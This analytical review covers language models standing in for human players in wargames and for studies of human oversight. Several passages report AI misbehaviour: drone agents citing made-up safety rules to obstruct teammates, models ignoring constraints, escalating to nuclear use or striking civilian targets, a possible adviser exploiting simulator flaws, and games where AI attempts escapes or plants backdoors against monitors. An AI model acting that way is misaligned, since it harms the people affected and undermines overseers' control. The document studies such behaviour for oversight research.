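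The alternative is to let players write whatever they want to do. A person or, often, another language model must then work out what happens and narrate the results ("How outcomes are scored, and by whom" covers models as judges). A menu makes answers easier to count, but it can leave out what a player would have done. To check for this, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models with fixed options, then repeated a small sample with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. On arms control, where the original menu offered only cooperation or refusal, 14 of 24 answers rejected both, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

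### A simulated drone operator

Volkova, in *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, applies these methods to oversight. The study, for the 2026 MODSIM World conference, describes a testbed for drone reconnaissance missions with three layers:

- The human operator, whose settings include expertise, situation awareness, vigilance and trust in the AI.
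- The AI agent, whose settings include how much it may do by itself and how well it copes with the unexpected.
- The environment, which covers fuel and the state of the engine, navigation, communications and camera payload.

Three AI agents fly the mission. The pilot carries out the actions, the navigator enforces the constraints, and the photographer tries to get the required images. If the best picture of a bridge requires a detour that would use up the fuel reserve, the photographer's goal favors the detour, but the navigator's constraints forbid it. A pilot trying to finish quickly may ignore both.

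Volkova describes two forms this conflict can take. In over-optimization, an agent picks an efficient but unsafe route and ignores the navigator's constraints. In "passive-aggressive compliance", an agent follows the agreed route but positions itself so that a teammate can't do its job, and may cite a safety rule that doesn't exist. An operator who checks only whether the drone stayed on its route would miss the second form.

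The software builds on Concordia, a toolkit for simulations with language-model agents. A "Simulation Master" keeps the official state of the world. The agents observe that state, look up relevant passages of operational doctrine, and submit their actions through a restricted interface, while the program logs every event. An experiment compares two groups of runs that differ in only one setting, such as the operator's vigilance. The program then finds risky events in the log, grades their severity, and calculates a score for each of ten kinds of risk, including missed anomalies and inadequate supervision.

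Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to see what caused a difference, but it can hide how settings affect each other. An operator's vigilance may matter a great deal when the agents act on their own but very little when they wait for approval. To find out, an experimenter would have to test different combinations of vigilance and autonomy.

A simulated operator with low vigilance may also not make the same mistakes as an inattentive person. The queueing models represented inattention as a delay that researchers had measured in people. If a modeller instead writes "you are not very attentive" in a role description, the language model has to generate the inattentive behavior itself. The best evidence on whether it can comes from a wargame.

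### Experts and simulated experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran the same game with people and with language models. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which a US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

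In the first move, each team recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The team could let the weapon work fully automatically, use it only for targeting, or not use it. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among the Chinese crews. In the second move, China either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo, and the team responded. The researchers randomly varied China's behavior, the weapon's stated accuracy and the training of its crew.

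In the simulated version, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material plus descriptions of six players, based on the backgrounds of the first 107 human participants. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then the team's decisions. Each configuration ran 80 times.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. China's behavior changed the choices of both people and models, but the weapon's accuracy changed neither. The counts of matching actions probably overstate how closely the models matched people, because "about as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences. The oldest model matched people on the most actions, so a more capable model is evidently not always a better stand-in.

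GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting. This is a serious discrepancy for research on oversight because it concerns how much of a decision people will hand to a machine. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also all had a stronger preference than people did for holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though avoiding escalation was one of them.

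The length of the simulated discussion, which the designer sets, also affected how aggressive the models were. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a discussion before deciding, their choices became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human teams, but they also chose more actions in total, which moved them further away. With longer discussions, GPT-4o became more aggressive than people.

In their discussions, simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when they were told they had to discuss the matter to reach agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's choices in either move. If such extreme descriptions had no detectable effect, a phrase about an operator's vigilance might also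 have little effect.

### Students and newer models

All three models in that study are long superseded. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with six models from early 2026. The human players were groups of students in US graduate programs, not experts. The four scenarios concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or an organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The groups then heard the results and chose again, except in the wildfire scenario.

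| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that rate in the first round, but none did in the second. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complex.

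Their prompt may explain the drop in agreement more simply. It has the model give every country's decisions for both rounds in a single reply. The students made their second choices after hearing and discussing the first-round results, but a model that answers everything at once has no results to react to. It also decides for all the rivals, so it has none of the uncertainty about them that a human group does. A rerun with one round per prompt would show whether the procedure caused the drop.

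The human data are also limited, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, or about one for each actor and type of action. Nobody knows how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two human groups typically agree on 55% of decisions, Gemini's 54% is about as good as a substitute for human players can get, but if they agree on 90%, it is poor. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study in which language models bargain over Greenland, has no human players, but it recommends that people play the same game with the same eight actions and role prompts. Having two human groups play each role would also show how often human groups agree with each other.

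### Why simulated leaders escalate

In 20 of Payne's 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The available moves included eight that conceded something to the opponent, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

League and Dawson expected to see the same thing. In their game, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, turns into a military crisis. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. In the first version, they held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

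League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't identify the cause. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had no menu and, at first, no specified goals.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to training data instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires others to believe them. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

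Payne's transcripts give League and Dawson some support. Claude, playing a rising power, justified a bold opening by quoting the scenario's line that "this opportunity may not come again". But objectives can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently in the same scenario. In one about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. Jensen and colleagues found similar differences between models using single questions. The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged across models from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

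Training data alone can't explain the change between League and Dawson's games, since a model's training is the same in all of them. But it might explain why a model told to win makes threats. The two explanations are compatible, and properly testing the one based on training data would require models trained on different texts.

The menu may also have contributed to the escalation in Payne's games. Its eight concessions ran from a minimal one to complete surrender, so all of them meant giving something up, whereas a player who writes freely can offer to withdraw if the other side does. The arms-control answers that rejected the menu in Jensen and colleagues' check were all conditional in this way, which suggests that adding a few conditional options might have reduced the escalation.

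Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of games. This difference in units explains part of the gap, because an average game in Payne's study had about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. This percentage rises with the length of the game, so it is a poor basis for comparing games of different lengths.

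### When a rule of the game looks like an effect of oversight

The same difficulty arises when researchers use language models in place of human players to compare oversight arrangements, because writing an arrangement into a game usually changes other rules. Suppose a researcher compares a commander who must approve each strike with one who can only veto it. In the veto prompt, the weapon will fire in 30 seconds unless the commander stops it, while the approval prompt has no time limit. If there are more strikes under the veto, the cause could be the veto or the deadline.

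Payne's results show how large the effect of a deadline might be. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. (The game against itself counts as two appearances.) As Payne acknowledges, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The researcher with the two commanders could give both the same external deadline, such as a missile that lands in 30 seconds. The arrangements would then differ only in what happens if the commander does nothing.

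Random events can mislead in the same way. Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more escalatory one, to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times the program had replaced a less escalatory choice. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would blame the model. If a designer has accidents happen only when machines act without approval, the arrangement with more autonomy will do worse because of that assumption.

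Wording is harder to hold constant, since two oversight arrangements need at least somewhat different descriptions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. The program supplies a fixed history of nine escalating rounds between two fictional countries, and the model decides the tenth. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In their own benchmark, the average share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the share by at most eight percentage points. A researcher could write five descriptions of each oversight arrangement and check whether the difference between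 arrangements is larger than the differences among descriptions of the same one.

Repeated runs are essential because the models' answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Repetition doesn't remove a bias that every run shares, however. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. The bias may matter less when comparing arrangements, because if it affects them all equally, the simulation still shows which one is better. It becomes a problem when it affects one arrangement more than another. For example, if the model standing in for a person never gets bored, having a person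 watch a reliable machine for hours would look safer than it is, while an arrangement that keeps the person busy would be much less affected.

Using language models as stand-ins makes it practical to test several rules at once. An experimenter could combine two arrangements (approval or veto), two kinds of objective (explicit or none) and two formats (menu or free text). This gives eight versions, or 400 games at 50 runs each. If approval leads to fewer strikes than the veto in all four combinations of objective and format, the result doesn't depend on either of those choices. If it does so only when players have an explicit objective, the effect of the arrangement depends on the objective.

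### Human variety

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever be able to conduct a matrix wargame the way a professional does. In these games, players argue over what their moves would achieve. People arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players. They forget things, and nobody knows exactly what or how much. They also play for the survival of the people or governments they represent, whereas Cohen thinks a model looks for the best output. Of these traits, at least forgetting was seen in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial.

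Variation between runs of a model is a poor substitute for differences between people. A cautious officer tends to stay cautious for the whole game, while a model that answers differently on each run may be showing only randomness. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, among teams that made de-escalatory choices in the first move, 65% of human teams made aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% of teams simulated with GPT-4, 85% with GPT-3.5 and 86% with GPT-4o. Restraint lasted less often in the simulated teams, although the gap for GPT-4 is small enough to be chance.

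This matters for oversight because one unusual person, such as a reviewer who approves everything or a junior officer who is afraid to object, may cause an arrangement to fail. A simulated staff that always agrees politely will rarely include either. Better role descriptions might help. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) presents VirtLab, a tool for simulating human teams. An expert user wanted its agents to tie their responses to real events instead of "generic personality templates". Lamparth and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each player, which would cost much more. Cohen's "ever" is stronger than the evidence supports, because the test with pacifists and sociopaths used models from 2024 or earlier. However, nobody has yet shown that newer models pass it.

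Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement. They would still use language models to write scenarios, predict what information players will ask for, and look for contradictions before the human players arrive. A trial run with models in the human roles could reveal that a veto always arrives after the weapon has fired, which would make the rest of the experiment pointless. Such runs can also suggest hypotheses. Payne's deadline result is a good reason to test deadlines on people, even if they turn out to react differently from GPT-5.2.

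League and Dawson want a larger role for AI players because they expect teams of people and AI to make more of the decisions in future. Their argument is strongest for the role of AI adviser, because a model in that role isn't a substitute for a person, provided that it is the same version, with the same instructions and tools, that the real staff would use. When models play the human roles, the results still need to be checked with human players. A researcher with only 48 expert teams could first run the 400 simulated games, choose the combination of objective and format in which the oversight arrangement seemed to matter most, and have half the teams play it with approval and half with a veto.

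## How outcomes are scored, and by whom

In a simulation, someone or something other than the commander has to determine whether the commander's missile hits. Wargamers call this adjudication, and they assign it to expert judges, to a computer model of combat or another task, or to a language model. The wargame researcher Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because everyone else has to act in the world that the adjudicator's rulings create. Adjudication matters for any comparison of oversight arrangements. If an operator vetoes a strike, for instance, the adjudicator's account of the target determines whether the veto was correct.

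### Experts, tables and combat models

Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's wargame of the 1820s, settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) explains that professionals still use both methods. Rules and data settle the result in rigid adjudication, while experts settle it in free adjudication. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the result.

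Experts can rule on any action a player thinks of, but in a large game they have to rule on a great many. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum*, summarize a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication at the US Naval War College. In one game, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. When a game has two moves a day, the adjudicators get about two hours for each, and sorting the orders can take a third of that time. Experts also disagree, because they base their rules on personal experience and hardly anyone has experience of a major naval war. Pellegrino doubted, for example, that anybody could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea.

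A combat model applies the same rules every time. STORM, a US military simulation that covers land, sea, air and space, can calculate 30 days of ground combat in seconds. But its assumptions about future weapons and enemy behavior may be wrong, and players may not notice. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argue that people will debate an expert's ruling but often accept a computer's without question, a form of automation bias. They would use models mainly where physics determines the outcome, such as which sensors can detect which ships, and to prepare tables of likely results for human adjudicators.

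Physics is often the easier part of an oversight study. At the 2022 forum, Craig Koerner of the college's Halsey Alfa wargaming program described a headquarters so overloaded with events that a vulnerable unit gets through unnoticed. He called this "incredibly hard to model". If a combat model leaves out this effect, overloaded and rested supervisors who give the same orders will get the same results, so the simulation can't show any benefit from reducing the load.

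### What Global 21 gained and lost

In 2026 the Naval War College tried out detailed simulation in Global 21, its largest wargame so far, which supported the US Pacific Fleet and involved more than 700 people over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe the results in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped the adjudicators work out which surface ships each side could find, locate and track. They used it for only some of the ships, in a part of the game where players' decisions depended on what they could detect, and it made the outcomes there more realistic.

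The simulation also disrupted the rhythm of the game. Players at the college normally write their orders, then wait, usually overnight, while the adjudicators work out what happened. Virtual Wizard needed exact positions, courses, speeds and numbers of missiles, as well as human decisions while it ran. Commanders at the level the game represented don't give such detailed orders. A few players therefore served as "Battle Watch" officers, who followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within the limits of their side's orders.

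This solved the practical problem by adding another layer of delegation, so analysts then had to separate the Battle Watch's decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs. That would be a serious complication in a game that compared oversight arrangements. A commander might approve a poor AI plan and still do well because a Battle Watch officer corrected it during the simulation, and the good result would be wrongly attributed to the oversight arrangement.

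Compton and his co-authors also warn that designers may be tempted to set the length of a turn by how long a model takes to run. If players can act only once per simulated hour, an operator who would stop a faulty weapon after one minute looks no better than one who would take fifty minutes.

Detailed simulation needs computing power, secure networks, space, and people who understand both the software and the weapons well enough to notice when a result makes no military sense. Compton and colleagues conclude that the expense is worthwhile when the research question depends on outcomes that human adjudicators can't credibly produce. Detailed simulation may be justified for studying whether a radar could have distinguished an airliner from a bomber in time, but not for studying whether the operator would have believed the radar, because a better radar model won't answer that question.

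The college also used AI tools to analyze the game, including MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. The tools were better at describing what had happened than at identifying what mattered, though Compton and colleagues limit this criticism to the tools available on their secure network. The problem was partly in the data, because several adjudicators might report the same engagement using different names for the same ship. Compton and colleagues recommend one identifier for each unit and a time-stamped record of every decision that links the player's reasons to the result. An oversight study needs such a record anyway, to establish who stopped what and when.

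### Language models as judges

Instructors at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication in Pacific Strategy, a three-day class game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to the college's online journal, War Room (2025), they gave a model both teams' plans and asked it to find where the plans conflicted and recommend an outcome. They set no criteria, so the model chose its own: the balance between risk and decisiveness, the combined use of different kinds of forces, and work with allies. The instructors decided the large battles themselves and had the model estimate the losses. They also corrected its occasional hallucinations.

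The instructors considered the game a success for teaching. The same procedure would be less suitable for research, because a model may score a plan highly for discussing allies well, whether or not the plan would work. The students had also used a language model to help write their plans. Research cited by Epstein found that AI judges tend to score their own text higher, so a team might have an advantage if the judging model had written most of its plan.

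Other organizations are testing similar uses. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot wargame that evaluated language models on applying the rules, among other tasks. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) describes bringing language models into AFSIM, a simulation that the US military uses to model weapons platforms. Here, the language model could turn written plans into instructions, and the simulation could determine what hits what.

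Epstein measured how much AI rulings vary, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. For each action, the player claims odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the source of the target number: the rulebook, an AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's number, an AI judge that chose the number freely, or a panel of four AI judges.

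When the same judge ruled on the same actions a second time, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if it had started from the rulebook's number, compared with 14% to 16% if it had decided freely. Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge added only about three percentage points, a difference that nine games are too few to confirm. The judge's instructions may therefore deserve more of a researcher's time than the choice of model.

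Totals can hide these changes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. This hardly matters for the overall success rate, but one of the published findings from these games rested on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every repeat run. Findings about oversight are likely to be fragile in this way because they depend on the few moments when the AI was wrong and a person could have stopped it. Epstein's test also measures only consistency, so it can't detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

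### Three designs for an AI-enabled staff

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations: Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*, published by CSIS in July 2025, Jensen and Strohmeyer asked language models to judge entire headquarters. They propose three possible replacements for the staff system that armies have used for 200 years, which has separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Each design is inspired by the work of a different sociologist.

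- The Networked staff keeps the sections but makes them much smaller and gives each an AI agent. The agents pass data directly to one another, and the people in each section review their agent's conclusions before these go to the commander.
- The Relational staff replaces the sections with competing clusters of AI agents, each of which produces a complete plan within seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses. This design has the fewest people.
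- The Adaptive staff follows the process of planning, carrying out and assessing an operation. A small human staff guides a planning agent, and other agents keep adjusting its plans as conditions change. People steer this process and make the decisions.

People make the final decision in all three designs, but they learn different things before they make it. In the Networked staff, specialists have examined each part of the plan. In the Relational design, the commander sees only finished plans that no other person has checked. In the Adaptive staff, people can follow a plan as it develops, although the agents also revise it among themselves.

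Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and a library of more than 200 texts on the sociologists, the history of staffs, and US and Chinese doctrine. The models described what each staff would look like, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how it would do against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade of Taiwan, a wave of precision strikes, and a landing. Each design got 90 scores in total. The fourth row below is recalculated from the first three.

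| | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Average of the three campaigns | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Overall mean that CSIS gives | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The last two rows should match, but they don't for the Adaptive staff. Uneven numbers of scores can't plausibly explain this, because about 94% of the Adaptive scores would have to come from the firepower strike to produce 4.39. The Adaptive staff still ranks first with 4.23, but its lead over the Relational staff shrinks from 0.49 to 0.33.

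The CSIS report also states that the Adaptive staff scored highest "across all models and scenarios". This is true of the combined average but not of each campaign, since the Relational staff clearly led in the landing. The overall mean is more likely to be wrong than the landing score, because Jensen and Strohmeyer discuss the Relational staff's lead in the landing and suggest reasons for it. However, a wrong landing score could account for both problems. It would have to be 4.70 to match the overall mean, and that would put the Adaptive staff first in every campaign.

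### What the significance tests show

CSIS tested the scores with analysis of variance, which compares differences between the designs' average scores with variation among scores for the same design. The differences between designs were statistically significant overall and in each campaign (p < 0.05), so the models' preferences were more consistent than random variation between answers would be likely to produce. The test doesn't show that an Adaptive staff would perform better, because the models based their opinions on descriptions they had read and written, not on the work of any staff.

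The 90 scores also come from only three models, so they can't be treated as 90 independent trials. Three officers who read about the designs and rated each one 30 times would still count as three raters. Collecting 900 scores per design with the same averages would make the p-values smaller without telling us any more about staffs. Even the three models aren't fully independent, since they used the same library and prompts and had probably learned from many of the same texts. A real trial would need many separate teams working under each design, and it would count each team as one observation.

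The test is also limited because a significant result shows only that at least one of the three averages differs from the others, not which one. It can't by itself confirm the Adaptive staff's lead over the second-place design.

The wording of the descriptions may have influenced the scores too. In the report's short summaries, the Networked staff is "potentially brittle" if the links between its agents break, and the Relational staff is brittle at the commander. The summary of the Adaptive staff mentions no comparable weakness, although a later chapter lists several, including overloaded staff and poor coordination. Simple checks would be to remove the names, shuffle the order and have someone who favors another design rewrite the descriptions. If the ranking changed, the scores had depended on how the designs were presented.

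Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge some of these limits. They call the results "only illustrative" and say that ideally the scores would have differed greatly between designs and very little between models. Instead, the three models gave significantly different scores to the Networked and Adaptive staffs, though the differences were small. The study also included three workshops in winter 2024, each with about ten officers who had over ten years' experience. The officers discussed what the models had written, which could expose an implausible argument, but they didn't try out the staffs. The main recommendation is a series of wargames to try them out.

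Some of the report's claims go beyond this evidence. It says smaller staffs generated more viable options faster than larger traditional ones, but the scoring covered no traditional staff and did not measure speed. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), written for a general audience, says the research team found that "the best model kept humans in the loop". That doesn't set the winning model apart, because people also review the agents' work in the Networked staff.

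The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI, funded the study. Strohmeyer used to work there and is now director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used. Scale AI also belongs to a group of companies building an AI planning system for US commands. These ties are a reason to want outside evaluation, though not proof that the conclusions are wrong. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend such evaluation themselves.

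Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganize staffs around AI agents. In Army War College experiments, language models couldn't reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember long exchanges. Newer models may do better, but a model with these weaknesses would have had trouble judging whether a staff's plan could get fuel to the right island in time, and might have scored the plan on how sensible it sounded.

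For oversight, the most important omission is a separate score for restraint. In discussing the blockade, Jensen and Strohmeyer say that the Relational staff's human switchers could be an irreplaceable safeguard in the first, ambiguous days, because they might show restraint where a faster system would escalate. Yet the Relational staff scored only 3.60 in the blockade, below the Adaptive staff's 4.07.

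### Why speed and victory are not enough

The Air Force's DASH trials mostly reported how quickly staffs and software produced plans, and how many of the plans were valid. Speed is a poor measure of oversight because a reviewer may finish fastest by not checking.

Winning is also an incomplete measure of oversight. At the Naval War College forum, Charles Starkey of the analysis company Group W described a 30-game tournament between an expert wargamer and a person with AI advice, with STORM calculating the results. In the first round, the unaided expert lost 94 aircraft and the AI-assisted side lost one. Burns and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the assisted player ever rejected the advice, so we can't tell from the result whether that player supervised the AI well or just obeyed it. STORM can also take orders from software that trains AI agents. If the adviser had trained in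 STORM, it might have learned to win by exploiting the simulator's flaws, which wouldn't work in a real battle.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measures something that a victory can conceal, which is whom the winner was willing to attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall used four measures:

- The civilian target rate tracks attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid.
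- The dual-use target rate tracks attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses. Such an attack may be lawful, so a high rate is a reason to look closer, not proof of a violation.
- The mean simulated non-combatant casualty value is the average civilian harm that a model was willing to accept.
- The maximum value is the worst harm it accepted.

The last two belong together because an average can hide a single disastrous strike. If nine strikes have a value of 5 and one has a value of 100, the average is only 14.5.

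All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The mean casualty value across the three models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a shorter game would have made them look more careful. Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

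No person supervised the models in these crises, so the figures describe the AI alone. To study oversight, an experimenter would calculate them twice, once for what the AI proposes and once for what goes ahead after human review. Suppose one reviewer stops three of LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes and another stops half of Gemini's 0.90. Someone who saw only the final figures, 0.47 and 0.45, might conclude that the two reviewers were equally good, but the first prevented 86% of the unlawful strikes and the second only 50%.

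Several other measures apply to civilian systems as well as weapons.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of the AI's wrong proposals that a person stops or corrects |
| Harmful vetoes | The share of its good proposals that a person blocks or makes worse |
| Time to intervene | The time from the start of a fault to the action that stops it, and how much time was available |
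| Recovery | The time and losses between a failure and a return to acceptable performance |

Evaluations need to report both the errors a reviewer catches and the good proposals it blocks, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, ten of them wrong. A cautious reviewer stops eight of the ten but also blocks 18 good proposals, while a more trusting one stops five and blocks two good ones. The cautious reviewer makes 20 mistakes and the trusting one makes seven. But the cautious reviewer is still the better choice if letting a wrong proposal through does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The experimenter should set the relative harm of these two mistakes before seeing the results, because it can determine which arrangement scores better.

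The average time to intervene can be misleading if it includes only the cases in which someone intervened. Suppose a fault causes harm after 30 seconds. Under one arrangement, operators stop it after about ten seconds in four cases out of ten and miss it in the rest. Under another, they stop it after 15 to 25 seconds in nine cases out of ten. The first has the better average, but the second prevents far more harm, so the share of faults stopped in time is a more useful measure. Timing should also start when the fault occurs, not when someone notices it. For the War College team that took half an hour to see the flaw in its AI-written plan, timing would start when the plan arrived.

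Planted errors make most of these measures easier to score. If the experimenter has labeled a hospital as an ammunition depot in the AI's data, nobody has to debate afterwards whether approving a strike on it was a mistake. An adjudicator still has to decide what the strike would have led to, but scorers can count the errors caught without that ruling.

Measuring recovery would best test the CSIS designs, because Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can take over when networks fail. An experimenter could assign several teams to each design, cut the links between their agents halfway through a simulated blockade, and time how long each team took to issue orders its forces could carry out. The Relational staff might do worst because it has so few people, or best if its commander already had several complete plans to choose from when the links went down.

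## Games between an overseer and a more capable AI system

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Counting the errors an overseer catches shows how well it oversees the AI it was tested on, but not how well it would oversee a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability by having language models play games against each other. One player, called the Guard, oversees the other, called the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight.

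### Ratings for both sides

The study uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the odds:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Engels and colleagues calculate two ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, from the results of all the pairings. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9.1% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

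They measure general ability with a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They then assume that skill at a game depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

- Below a minimum g₁, skill stays flat because the model can't really play.
- Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.
- Above g₂, skill is flat again because there is nothing left to gain.

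In the middle stage, skill at the game = starting skill + α × (g − g₁), where g is the model's general skill and g₁ is the general skill at which this stage begins. If α is 0.5, a model that is 100 points better in general is 50 points better at the game.

Engels and colleagues used a counting game to check this shape. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each language model wrote a program to play it, and the programs played each other. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16, so a model that finds this strategy can't improve further. The ratings showed the expected plateau, climb and second plateau, with some deviations among the weaker models.

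This is a fair test of the curve's shape, but skill at a game with a perfect strategy must eventually plateau, while skill at oversight may not. Engels and colleagues assume in their predictions about oversight that skill keeps rising in a straight line.

### The four oversight games

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
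| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden enemy by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden malicious function | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the AI mostly doesn't | 9.4% |

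The last column is an extrapolation. The 14 models tested in early 2025 had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points. The predictions also assume that the chain of overseers has the best number of steps, which is explained in the next part.

These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the games, because random play wins some games more often than others. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Engels and colleagues point this out and add that random players almost never win the other games, but that seems wrong for Mafia. If each vote removed a random player, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that open with a vote and 46.7% of games that open with the enemy's first move. The predicted 13.5% would mean that discussion leaves the villagers much worse off than random voting. A persuasive enemy might cause that,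 but the straight lines also may not hold that far out.

In Backdoor Code, the Guard also wins whenever the attacker fails to produce a working backdoor. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no more likely to escape detection, so much of the attackers' improvement was in programming rather than deception. Some of the Guards' early success came from attackers' programming failures and would disappear as models became better programmers, even if the Guards remained equally good at detection.

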